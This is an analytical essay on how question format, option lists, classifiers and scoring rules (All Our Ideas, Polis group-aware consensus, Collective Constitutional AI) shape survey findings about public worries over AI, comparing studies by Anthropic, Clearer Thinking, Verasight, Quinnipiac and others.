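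Quadratic voting is also sensitive to how finely the organisers divide the list. A person who spends 36 credits on misuse buys six votes. If the organisers split misuse into scams, deepfakes and bioweapons, she can spend 12 credits on each and buy about 3.5 votes for each, or more than ten in total. Dividing a category into k equal parts multiplies the votes that the same credits can buy by √k, even if her views haven't changed.

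## What polls and mass interviews find when they ask differently

Between September and December 2025, four studies asked people what worried them about AI. Job loss came first in one, unreliable AI in another, and misinformation in the other two. Opinion probably didn't move that much in four months, so most of the disagreement must come from whom the researchers asked and how. Comparing the studies can rule out some explanations, even though nobody designed them as an experiment.

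### A list against an interview

Anthropic ran two of the studies. In the first, the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in November and December for Anthropic Public Record, a new survey series (Anthropic, 2026). Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, flagged each one that concerned them personally, and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. The top three were job loss (64%), cognitive dependency, meaning AI leaving people unable to think for themselves (56%), and misinformation (52%).

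For one week in December, the company also invited everyone with an account on its chatbot, Claude, to an interview, and 80,508 people took part, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. A version of Claude asked everyone a fixed set of questions and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. Other Claude-based programs then sorted the transcripts into categories. The most common concern was unreliability, such as invented facts and fake citations (26.7%), ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and human autonomy (21.9%). Only 6.7% raised existential risk.

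The two studies differed in at least five ways.

| | Survey | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| People | Americans aged 16 and over, from YouGov's online panel | Claude users in 159 countries |
| Hopes for AI | A separate question | Asked first, then concerns that ran against them |
| Criterion | Personal concern | Conflict with a person's hopes or values |
| Task | Flag harms on a list, then rate them | Answer in one's own words |
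| What counted | "Somewhat worried" or more | A concern that the classifier found in the answer |

Differences in AI use explain only part of the gap between the survey and the interviews. In the survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. But 54% is still more than twice the 22.3% from the interviews. Geography explains even less, because 24.6% of interviewees in North America raised jobs or the economy, barely more than the worldwide figure.

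The list probably accounts for most of the gap in levels. Each of its 20 harms worried at least a quarter of the survey's respondents. Together with the higher percentages for the top three, this means the average respondent worried about at least roughly six harms. The interviewees, who had to think of concerns themselves, named 2.3 on average. Experiments comparing open and closed questions find the same pattern.

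The list alone doesn't explain why unreliability overtook job loss. The interview began by asking what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand. It also asked whether AI had taken a step towards that vision, and 19% of people described AI falling short, for example by giving inaccurate answers. The interview then asked for concerns about developments "contrary to your vision or what you value". For a woman who has just said she wants AI to do her accounts, an obvious answer is that it might get the sums wrong.

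Claude users also have more experience of AI's mistakes than the general public. Among interviewees who described unreliability getting in the way of good decisions, 79% had seen it themselves. Most of those who feared economic displacement were anticipating it rather than experiencing it. Interviewing Claude users may therefore explain much of unreliability's high rank, though it explains little of the gap on job loss. The interviews can't separate the effect of using Claude from the effect of talking about hopes first, since every interviewee did both.

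Unreliability may not have been on the survey's list of 20 harms. Anthropic's account of the survey names seven of them, and unreliability isn't among them: job loss, cognitive dependency, misinformation, criminal use, surveillance, terrorism and AI "going rogue". If the list left unreliability out, the survey could not have ranked it, and some people who worry about wrong answers may have chosen misinformation instead. If the list included it, it came fourth or lower, with between 25% and 50%. In that case, unreliability may have worried at least as many people in the survey as in the interviews, and still have ranked below job loss because the list raised the figure for job loss much more.

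### What the interviewer and the classifier add

An AI interviewer can ask follow-up questions of tens of thousands of people, which would be very expensive with human interviewers. These follow-ups can change the results. Many people first said they wanted AI to make them more productive, but when the interviewer asked what that would do for them, they talked about other things, such as spending time with family. A text box in an ordinary questionnaire would have recorded only the first answer. Each person's answer about their hopes went into a single category, so a follow-up question could change which one.

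Concerns were counted differently, because one interview could count towards several. Anthropic notes that unreliability often came up alongside other concerns rather than as a person's main worry, whereas concern about jobs and the economy was the strongest predictor of overall attitude to AI. If the classifier had picked one main concern per person, jobs might well have come first.

The figure for unreliability also depends on how much of the interview is classified. It is 27% when the classifier is applied to answers to the question about concerns, but 37% when it is applied to the whole interview to detect unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions. A similar search for economic displacement gives 18%. Unreliability therefore leads jobs by 4 points on the first count and 19 on the second, though the second defines the economic concern more narrowly.

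The categories are debatable too. To illustrate concern about misinformation, Anthropic quotes someone complaining of an assistant that "sounds sure but is often wrong", which sounds more like unreliability. The survey's "cognitive dependency" also overlaps with two categories from the interviews, autonomy (21.9%) and cognitive atrophy (16.3%). Merging those two would give a total between 21.9% and 38.2%, depending on how many people raised both. The merged category would have come first if at least a third of the people who mentioned atrophy had not also mentioned autonomy.

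### Two more American lists

Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a survey that Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes tools and research on reasoning, ran in October 2025. In it, 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI, shown one at a time in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation, including deepfakes, had the highest average rating, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control and job loss.

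The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,519 American adults in early September 2025. According to Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026), 86% were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation, 82% about job loss and 81% about bias.

The table shows where some of the main risks ranked in all four studies. A dash means the risk was not on the list or the published results don't include its rank.

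| Risk | Anthropic survey | Clearer Thinking | Verasight | Anthropic interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 1st | 4th | 2nd | 2nd |
| Misinformation | 3rd | 1st | 1st | 6th |
| Cognitive dependency or atrophy | 2nd | – | – | 4th |
| Unreliability | – | – | – | 1st |
| Superintelligence or existential risk | – | 13th | – | 13th |

Clearer Thinking's list omitted unreliability, the top concern in the interviews, and cognitive dependency, the second in Anthropic's survey. The organisers had searched the internet for worries people expressed about AI, so even a fairly careful search can miss important ones. Travis M. also lists concerns that became more prominent while the study was under way, including the environmental effects of data centres and children's access to inappropriate content.

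Some of the disagreement may come from wording. Verasight asked about "misinformation in AI output", which could easily include a chatbot's honest mistakes. Clearer Thinking defined its item as people using AI to spread falsehoods, and gave deepfakes and swarms of fake accounts as examples. Both items ranked first, but perhaps for different reasons. Verasight's may be closer to what Anthropic's interviewees called unreliability.

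The ranking of bias varies even more between surveys than that of misinformation. Bias was almost level with job loss in Verasight's poll, but Clearer Thinking's respondents ranked ideological bias eighth and discrimination tenth, and only about 5% of Anthropic's interviewees mentioned bias and discrimination. Respondents could read "bias" on Verasight's list as political slant or as unfair treatment, so people with quite different worries can choose it.

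The differences between Clearer Thinking's and Verasight's results on job loss mean less than they appear to. Clearer Thinking surveyed 403 people, too few to clearly separate job loss from all of the top three risks. In Verasight's poll, misinformation led by only four points, with a margin of error of 3.3 points.

### Flags and cut-offs

The share of people who are worried differs much more between the surveys than the ranking of risks does. Misinformation worried 52% of people in Anthropic's survey and 86% in Verasight's. Both surveys counted every answer above the lowest on the scale, starting at "somewhat worried" in Anthropic's and "somewhat concerned" in Verasight's, so the cut-off can't explain the gap.

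A stricter cut-off for counting people as concerned would have changed the headlines a lot. Verasight's full results for misinformation were 33% extremely concerned, 26% very concerned, 28% somewhat concerned, 9% not at all concerned and 5% unfamiliar with the topic. A headline could accurately say that 86% of Americans are at least somewhat concerned, 58% are at least very concerned, or 33% are extremely concerned. Leaving out people who were unfamiliar with the topic would raise the 86% to 90%.

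Anthropic's flagging step is a more likely explanation for the gap. People who didn't flag a harm presumably counted as not worried about it, and someone mildly concerned about misinformation might not bother to flag it in a list of 20. Verasight did not let respondents skip items this way.

Flagging can also change the order of the risks. Suppose 40% of people are very concerned about misinformation and 45% are somewhat concerned, while 60% are very concerned about job loss and 20% are somewhat concerned. If everyone rates both risks, misinformation leads on total concern by 85% to 80%. If people flag risks first, and everyone who is very concerned about a risk flags it but only half of those who are somewhat concerned do, job loss leads by 70% to 62.5%. Counting only people who are very concerned would also put job loss ahead.

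This could explain why job loss came first in Anthropic's survey and second in Verasight's, but Clearer Thinking's results count against it. If people felt more strongly about job loss than about misinformation, job loss should also have done well on Clearer Thinking's average ratings, which rise more with strong concern than with mild concern, but it came fourth.

Anthropic's request to flag harms of *personal* concern might also have affected the answers, because people tend to worry more about society than about themselves. In Clearer Thinking's survey, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. The gap is especially wide for jobs. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs, but only 30% feared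 it would make their own jobs obsolete, as Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports a similar Gallup figure, 27% of workers, for a question about technology in general.

Anthropic's 64% is much closer to the figure for jobs in general, so most respondents seem to have taken "personally concerned" to mean that the issue bothered them, not that they expected to lose their own job.

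### One fear in several formats

Public fear that AI could end in catastrophe can vary widely with the question format. The figures below come from the studies above and four other sources. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September, included a direct question about human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports an early-summer poll of 3,008 registered voters. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 Americans about AI and extinction in April 2023. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* tracks what Americans consider the country's biggest problem.

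| What people had to do | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Say how concerned they are that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Choose between harm by humans using AI and harm by autonomous AI agents | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 33% more concerned about agents, 52% about humans |
| Say whether extinction because of AI is likely | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% likely |
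| Judge the chance of extinction from AI within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Judge the same chance within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Rate 16 concerns about AI | Travis M., October 2025 | Superintelligence 13th |
| Name concerns in an open interview | Anthropic, December 2025 | 6.7% raised existential risk |
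| Pick the likeliest cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% AI, 42% nuclear war |
| Name the country's most important problem | Gallup, September 2026 | 1% named advances in computers or technology |

In September 2026, one poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival, and another found that only 1% named technology of any kind, without prompting, as the country's most important problem. Both can be accurate, because someone may be very concerned about a disaster she considers unlikely or decades away and still think inflation is the bigger problem today.

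Part of the difference comes from the word "concerned". Rethink Priorities criticised an earlier YouGov question about AI ending the human race because "concerned" could refer to how likely people thought it was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. It therefore asked separately how likely people thought extinction was and how much they worried about AI day to day. In 2023, 72% of Americans worried little or not at all in daily life. When YouGov asked about the likelihood of extinction without a time limit, 44% called it very or somewhat likely. When Rethink Priorities set a limit of 50 years, half as many called it at least moderately likely, although the answer scales also differed.

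Asking people to pick a single cause of extinction lowers the figure further, because it leaves out people who would rank AI second. AI also ranked behind climate change, asteroids and pandemics, but these results are from spring 2023 and may well be out of date.

People can still be concerned about a risk that ranks low on a long list. Superintelligence came 13th in Clearer Thinking's survey, but its average rating was above "somewhat concerned". It ranked low because 12 other concerns, most of the other items on the list, scored even higher. Readers need both the rank and the average rating to see this.

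Gallup asks people to name the most important problem facing the country today and offers no list of answers. In Yeager and colleagues' experiments, almost no one mentioned the environment when asked this way. In April 2026, only 1% of Gallup's respondents named the environment or climate change, and 11% named inflation. In the same month, Pew Research Center's *Money in politics, health care affordability rank as top national problems* asked about each problem by name and found that 39% of Americans called climate change a very big problem and 66% said the same of inflation. Gallup's figure was a sixth of Pew's for inflation, but roughly a fortieth for climate change. AI's tiny share in Gallup's results is therefore weak evidence that Americans don't care about it.

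Jain reads more into a similar gap. In that poll, only 6% of voters listed AI among their top two issues, and a quarter thought AI was likely to cause extinction but left it off their list. Jain concludes in the headline that these voters "don't care", but choosing only two issues from all of politics is a demanding test of concern. A voter might leave AI out because she doubts that any politician could do much about it.

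Comparing different questions can also exaggerate a change over time. Quinnipiac's 73% is 27 points higher than the 46% of Americans who told YouGov in 2023 that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. Some of that gap probably comes from the change of pollster and wording. Quinnipiac asked whether AI could "threaten" human survival, which is a weaker claim than AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a smaller rise on its own question. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

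Offering a "not sure" option also affects results. Only about 2% of respondents gave no opinion on Quinnipiac's question about human survival. Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that when Pew offers "not sure" on questions about AI, the share choosing it can reach the high teens or low 20s.

### What stays the same

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from 2026 that asked different questions about AI, and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. Each survey sampled people either by dialling random phone numbers or by recruiting a panel mostly through random addresses. Roser excluded polls that anyone can sign up for, because their results can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when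 Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

That criterion would also exclude Anthropic's survey, since people choose to join YouGov's panel. The survey's 51,993 respondents bring the margin of error down to 0.6 points, but a large sample can't correct for differences between people who join panels and people who don't. Weighting helps only with the characteristics the pollster weights by, such as age and education.

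In the Ipsos survey, 17% of people called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". The table shows the balance of opinion in Roser's other four surveys. Some of its figures come from Semafor and from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*.

| Survey, 2026 | Negative | Positive | Negative answers per positive one |
|---|---|---|---|
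| Pew, June | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited | 5.8 |
| Bentley–Gallup, May | Nearly 40% more harm than good | 9% more good | About 4 |
| Annenberg, June–July | 42% expect a negative impact | 17% positive | 2.5 |
| Quinnipiac, March | 55% more harm than good | 34% more good | 1.6 |

All four lean the same way, but the ratio varies by a factor of more than three, so the direction is a safer finding than the size of the lead. The ratio varies partly because Pew offered a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose. If most of that group had leaned towards excitement when forced to choose, Pew's result would have looked much like Quinnipiac's.

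Even the direction of the results has not always been this consistent. In early 2023, a Monmouth University poll found that 41% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good and 9% expected more good. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found the reverse, with 48% expecting more good and 31% more harm. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have frightened people, and Rethink Priorities had offered answers covering more degrees of good and harm. So "no matter how you ask" fits opinion in 2026 better than AI polling in general.

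Trends can depend on the question too. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In the Bentley–Gallup survey, by contrast, attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Semafor reports that the share saying AI does "more harm than good" rose about eight points, from 31%. Schuman's advice to trust changes over time more than absolute levels is still sensible, but one pollster's trend doesn't establish that the public has changed its mind.

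Polls that asked about the pace of AI in different ways got similar answers. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported in October that 64% of Americans in an AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. A few weeks earlier, Quinnipiac had offered four policies and found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

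These results are weak evidence of how people rank the risks, because someone can be negative about AI for any reason. The most consistent finding about ranking is that people worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI turning against humans. In Anthropic's survey, criminal use, surveillance and terrorism ranked above AI going rogue. The top three concerns in Clearer Thinking's study were things that people do with AI, and in the interviews malicious use came up about twice as often as existential risk. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose directly between the two, misuse led by 19 points.

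This pattern depends on what counts as AI turning against humans. Interviewees often raised a milder loss of control, such as AI making decisions without oversight. Anthropic classed this under autonomy, which ranked well above malicious use (21.9% versus 13.0%). A pollster who asked about "humans gradually losing control to AI" might therefore find that it ranked above misuse, even if "AI going rogue" still ranked below misuse.

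### What random assignment would add

None of these comparisons can measure how much each design choice matters. Anthropic's survey and interviews differed in at least five ways. If each difference had only two versions, there would be 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and the two studies cover two of them. The figures for heavy AI users and for North America narrow down the explanations, but they can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the list, the conversation about hopes or the classifier. The effects may also depend on one another. For example, talking about hopes first might matter a great deal in an open interview but hardly at all when people are given a list.

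Anthropic could have separated them by showing a random half of its American interviewees the list of 20 harms instead of the open question about concerns. Both halves would have been Claude users who had just talked about their hopes, so any difference beyond chance would have come from how people gave their concerns and how Anthropic counted them. Asking another random group about concerns before hopes would have tested the effect of talking about hopes first.

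In its one randomised comparison, Clearer Thinking showed about half of its respondents a one-sentence definition of each concern and the rest the same definition plus a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher in the group that saw the longer descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Travis M. concludes that giving people more detail is unlikely to skew such surveys much.

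That is reassuring about the overall level of concern, but less so about the ranking. A confidence interval centred on 0.14 that includes zero must also include 0.28, and many neighbouring concerns were too close together for the study to separate. The average across all 16 concerns could also hide changes in opposite directions. If a vivid description made people more worried about superintelligence and a dull one made them less worried about inequality, the two could change places while the average stayed the same.

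## Exercises in which the public writes the options: wiki surveys and collective constitutions

Letting participants add their own options can bring in risks the organisers missed and better descriptions of those they had thought of. But the organisers still write the question and the first options, remove some submissions and decide how to summarise the results. Those choices shaped several headline findings in the best-known exercise of this kind on AI risks.

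### How a wiki survey works

Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, proposed a survey that grows as people answer it, much as Wikipedia grows as people edit it. It asks a single question and shows two answers at a time. A participant picks one, or says she can't decide, and then gets another pair. She can stop after one vote or cast hundreds, and she can add her own idea at any point. If the organisers approve it, later participants vote on it too, whereas ideas written in the "other" box of an ordinary survey aren't shown to other participants for judgement.

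The New York City Mayor's Office ran a wiki survey in 2010 that began with 25 statements about how to make the city greener. Over four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and submitted 464 ideas, of which the office accepted 244. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from participants. In a similar survey on education by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, seven of the top ten came from participants.

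These results are less impressive than they look. Participants had written 91% of the ideas in the New York pool and 81% of those in the OECD's, so a random order would have put about nine of their ideas in New York's top ten and about eight in the OECD's. Salganik and Levy found that participants' ideas scored lower on average than the seed ideas, but some ranked at the top because participants' ideas were far more numerous and their scores varied more.

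The successful ideas either were new to the organisers or reworded a familiar aim. One new proposal, to plug ships into the electricity grid so that they don't idle in port, cut across two policy areas that the office handled separately. The winning idea in New York, to keep the drinking water clean by banning fracking in the city's watershed, reworded what officials would have written as "protect the watershed".

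All Our Ideas, the website that Salganik and Levy built for these surveys, gives each idea the score

100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2).

A new idea starts with a score of 50, and each vote moves it less than the one before. The score estimates how often an idea would beat a randomly chosen rival, so the ranking behaves like a Borda count. The score also gives someone who votes 100 times 100 times the influence of someone who votes once. Salganik and Levy's fuller statistical model avoids this by estimating how much each person values every idea, including ideas they never saw, and then counting everyone equally. The two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.95 in both surveys, so heavy voters don't seem to have changed the results much.

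Ideas submitted late are a harder problem because they have less time to collect votes. The original website partly corrected for this by showing pairs with few votes more often.

### Why the participants' statements came top

In a 2023 exercise with OpenAI, the Collective Intelligence Project used All Our Ideas to have 1,000 Americans complete a sentence about what they wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe. The project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that the final pool had 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants. The five highest-scoring statements all came from participants.

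| Place | What people wanted to make sure of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People fully understand AI and don't over-rely on something they don't understand | 67 |
| 2 | There are "sufficient regulations" to make AI good for society | 66 |
| 3 | AI has controls for fact-checking, hate speech and violence, and refuses harmful questions | 64 |
| 4 | AI "is used to help (not hurt) people" | 64 |
| 5 | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are transparent | 63 |

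Sheer numbers can't explain this result as they could in New York, because participants wrote only 32% of the pool. If the order had been random, the chance of their taking all five places would have been

(44/136) × (43/135) × (42/134) × (41/133) × (40/132) ≈ 0.003,

or about 0.3%. So something gave these statements an advantage.

The organisers may have missed what people cared about, but most of the subjects in the top five were already on their agenda. The seeds covered kinds of harm, who should measure and reduce them, and whether the public should see the results, so regulation, misuse and transparency were hardly new. Overreliance on technology that people don't understand is more likely to be a concern they missed. Citizens Foundation, which provides the All Our Ideas platform, does think the public added to the agenda, saying that it "did not simply validate an expert agenda; it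 expanded it".

Broad wording probably helped more. Few people would vote against using AI to help rather than hurt. The third statement names several dangers, so it can attract people who worry about any one of them. Small differences in wording also seem to have mattered a lot elsewhere in the ranking. A statement about AI being "used to spread misinformation" came 8th, while one about AI being "used for disinformation" came 35th, although the two describe nearly the same worry. Broad wording isn't always an advantage, though, as the fracking ban in New York shows.

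Chance may also have contributed, because a score based on few votes can easily be too high. If the 44 statements had no real advantage and each had 50 votes, the best would typically score about 65 by luck, close to the actual top score of 67. The fifth best would score only about 59, compared with an actual 63. With fewer votes each, the fifth best could reach 63 by luck, but the top score would then usually be well above 67. Luck might therefore explain the order within the top five, or one or two of the places, but probably not all five.

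On this evidence, participants mostly contributed better or broader wording for concerns the organisers already had. A follow-up could test this by having one writer rewrite the seed statements and the participants' statements in the same style, then asking new people to vote on them.

### How the design shaped the findings

The sentence that people had to complete assumes that AI can be made safe and asks what they want to ensure. An answer like "sufficient regulations" fits easily, but someone who fears losing her job first has to turn that fear into a demand, such as retraining for people whom AI replaces.

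The seeds leaned the same way. The project aimed for results that could guide evaluations of AI models, so it wrote seeds about the nature of the harm, who is affected, and measurement and mitigation. The seeds about measurement and mitigation put questions of governance into the pool before anyone took part.

The organisers also removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and statements they "could not action on". Their example of the last kind is "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." This is a real opinion about AI risk, and deleting it meant nobody could vote on it. The opposite extreme, a call to get rid of regulations and "just let it run wild", stayed in the pool. It came last with a score of 20, and the Collective Intelligence Project cites this result as evidence that people reject a "Wild West" approach to AI.

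That finding is still reasonable, since the call for sufficient regulation came second. But a statement that AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons scored only 35, the third-lowest result. Participants may have disliked extreme demands in either direction. Opposition to AI as such might have scored just as badly, but participants never got to vote on it.

The most quoted finding, that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk, also depends on how the project sorted the statements. It used 15 categories of 3 to 32 statements each. The sizes add up to 166, so some statements must have counted in more than one category. It then ranked the categories by the average score of their statements. Oversight, understanding and governance came first, and misuse was fourth.

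Averaging scores lowers the rank of a category that contains weak statements along with strong ones. Suppose five statements about oversight all score 58, while misuse has ten statements that score 65 and nine obscure ones that score 49. Misuse averages about 57 and ranks below oversight, even though it contains the ten highest-scoring statements. A long list of misuses, some of them unfamiliar, could produce this result without anyone caring less about misuse.

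Governance also has an advantage in pairwise votes. Say one person worries most about jobs, another about misinformation and a third about bias. Each ranks her own worry first and "somebody should oversee AI" second, because oversight might help with her worry. Oversight then beats each specific risk by two votes to one, even though nobody ranked it first. The finding may mean only that people want someone to oversee AI but disagree about which risk is worst.

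Other positions in the category ranking are just as hard to interpret. "Advanced AI", which includes AI systems taking over, came sixth, three places above "Social & Economic", which includes jobs. This order is little evidence of how people rated the jobs statements, because the "Social & Economic" average also covers statements about GDP, inequality, democracy and the environment. It therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the polls in which job loss is near the top and AI takeover near the bottom.

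The finding on overreliance is based largely on the top statement and on a discussion with six participants. The organisers chose the six by contacting the first few people who had expressed interest and checking that they were serious and available. One of them compared AI to GPS, which she thought had stopped people from memorising their surroundings, and said that she could see herself "falling into that same trap". The discussion helps explain what people mean by overreliance, but it doesn't show how many share the worry. The category on AI's effects on thinking skills came only 12th of 15, though it contained just three statements.

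The same report includes OpenAI's response. The company had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and attended the discussion. It agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and a clearer explanation, and pointed to existing work, including a network of outside testers and grants to ten teams studying public input. It said it was committed to research and partnerships "aligned with the report's recommendations", but it didn't promise a particular evaluation or set a deadline. It had agreed only to consider the results and respond, which it did.

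### Ranking other people's options

In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) had the public rank options that came from prominent people in AI rather than from the public. The 330 American participants first wrote down their own fears and hopes, then read the views of people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Finally, each participant saw ten random pairs from a set of 20 fears and 20 hopes taken from the influencers' interviews. They had to imagine looking back from ten years in the future and say which item in each pair they wished "we spent the money on".

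Reduced employment was the most common theme in what participants wrote, with 144 mentions, but no item about job loss made the top ten of the ranking. The top three items were upholding human rights, using AI for scientific breakthroughs and not letting AI operate without human oversight. Preventing AI from destroying humanity came sixth. Moreira and colleagues conclude that the public fears AI getting out of control, which fits the ranking better than it fits what people wrote.

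Participants had read the influencers' views before the second task. They were also now choosing from someone else's list, and the question was now about money. A person can fear for her job and still doubt that spending would save it. The study can't separate the effects of these changes, but it shows how different the same people's priorities can look within one session.

It also supports the idea that broad statements beat specific ones. Avoiding AI that people can use to cause violence came 5th, while avoiding the use of AI to develop new pathogens, a particularly deadly example, came 34th. Upholding human rights came 1st, and removing bias from AI hiring tools came 30th. All four statements came from the influencers, so the gaps can't reflect a difference between experts' and the public's concerns. Each item appeared in only about 165 comparisons, so its win rate has a margin of error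 of roughly 8 points, but gaps of almost 30 places out of 40 are unlikely to be chance.

Human oversight did well in both exercises, regardless of who wrote the options. That makes it a safer finding than the ranking of any one harm, though both exercises asked people what they wanted done.

### From public statements to a constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a language model on rules that the public had helped to write. Anthropic was already using Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to prefer responses that follow a written list of principles, its constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two organisations replaced Anthropic's list with one from the public. Participants chose rules for a chatbot rather than ranking risks, but many of the rules name a harm to avoid, and the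 organisers faced the same choices as they would in a risk survey.

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but the recruitment company's tools did not let them match on race. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months, because pilots without this filter had attracted a lot of spam. The researchers assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. But hearing of ChatGPT is a much lower bar than talking and reading about generative AI, so the sample probably represents Americans who were already interested in AI.

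The organisers wrote 21 seed statements after participants in pilots without them were confused about what to propose. They took seven from Anthropic's existing constitution and tried to make the rest varied. For example, one seed put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare.

Participants voted on Polis, an online platform where people see one statement at a time and agree, disagree or pass. They had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. They cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements.

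Moderation reduced the pool to 275 statements. Most of the criteria were the same as in the risk exercise, and the organisers again removed some requests that they couldn't carry out. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. That is a sensible reason to leave the rule out of a constitution, but a ranking of what people want should still include the concern.

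Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference to the result, because only 21 of the 275 statements were seeds and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. But several seeds ended up in the final constitution, alone or merged with similar statements from participants. Seeds also showed everyone what a good statement looked like. This influence is hard to measure without giving different participants different seeds.

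### Group-aware consensus

The organisers then ranked the 275 statements by group-aware consensus to decide which to keep. They used this measure, which gives higher scores to statements with support across groups of people who otherwise disagree. Polis finds these groups from the votes alone, by placing participants who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map and then dividing the map into clusters.

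The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula. For a statement s,

G(s) = Π (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2), multiplied over all groups,

where each group contributes its own agrees and votes on the statement. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half for a group that hasn't voted yet, and they hardly matter once there are many votes. They also hold back newcomers. A statement with three votes from each of two groups, all in favour, scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, less than one with 85% support in two large groups.

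Suppose Polis divides the participants into a group of 80% and a group of 20%.

| Statement | Support in the large group | Support in the small group | Support overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 78% | 0.27 |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

More people agree with Statement A, but Statement B scores higher on group-aware consensus because most of the small group rejects A. A small group can effectively veto a statement if nearly all its members oppose it.

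The result depends on how the software divides participants into groups, as the Computational Democracy Project warns. Suppose it splits the large group into three, with support for each statement the same in all three. A now scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.22, and B scores 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.18. A now ranks above B, although no one has changed a vote. Each extra group multiplies A's score by 0.9 but B's by 0.65, so B's score falls faster.

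The measure doesn't always favour equal support, either. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, give the example of a statement that 60% of people support, in a population divided into groups of 70% and 30%. If support is 60% in both groups, the score is 0.36. If everyone in the small group supports it but only 43% of the large group does, the score rises to 0.43. A statement that most of the majority doesn't support can therefore score higher than one that most people in both groups support. Remesh, another platform for public consultation, instead uses the lowest approval rate in any group, which gives equal support the higher score.

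Blair and colleagues' main criticism is that a single division into groups can miss important disagreements, so they propose looking at many divisions. To score a statement, their method goes through each statement in the pool, splits people into those who approve of it and those who don't, checks how well the statement being scored does on both sides, and averages the results. In tests on data from Polis and from French presidential elections, their measures were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's approach.

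Missing votes were a problem for the constitution because each person voted on only about a seventh of the statements. Polis sorted participants into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. If the votes were spread evenly, each statement received about 139, roughly 49 of them from the smaller group. If 85% of those 49 votes were in support, the margin of error would be about 10 points.

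That matters because many statements probably scored close to the organisers' cut-off. The organisers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, equivalent to 85% support in both groups, and the median score was 0.70. If measured support in the smaller group for a statement at the cut-off had been 75% instead of 85%, its score would have been 0.64 and they would have left it out.

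Matching the length of the company's constitution made the two models easier to compare, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" threshold. But it also meant that the length of the company's document determined how much of the public's input was used.

Next, three researchers independently merged overlapping statements and settled their differences by discussion. For example, they combined "AI should be easily understandable" and a statement asking for clear and concise answers into one principle. Merging prevented ideas from gaining extra weight just because many people had submitted them, though the researchers had to judge what counted as a duplicate.

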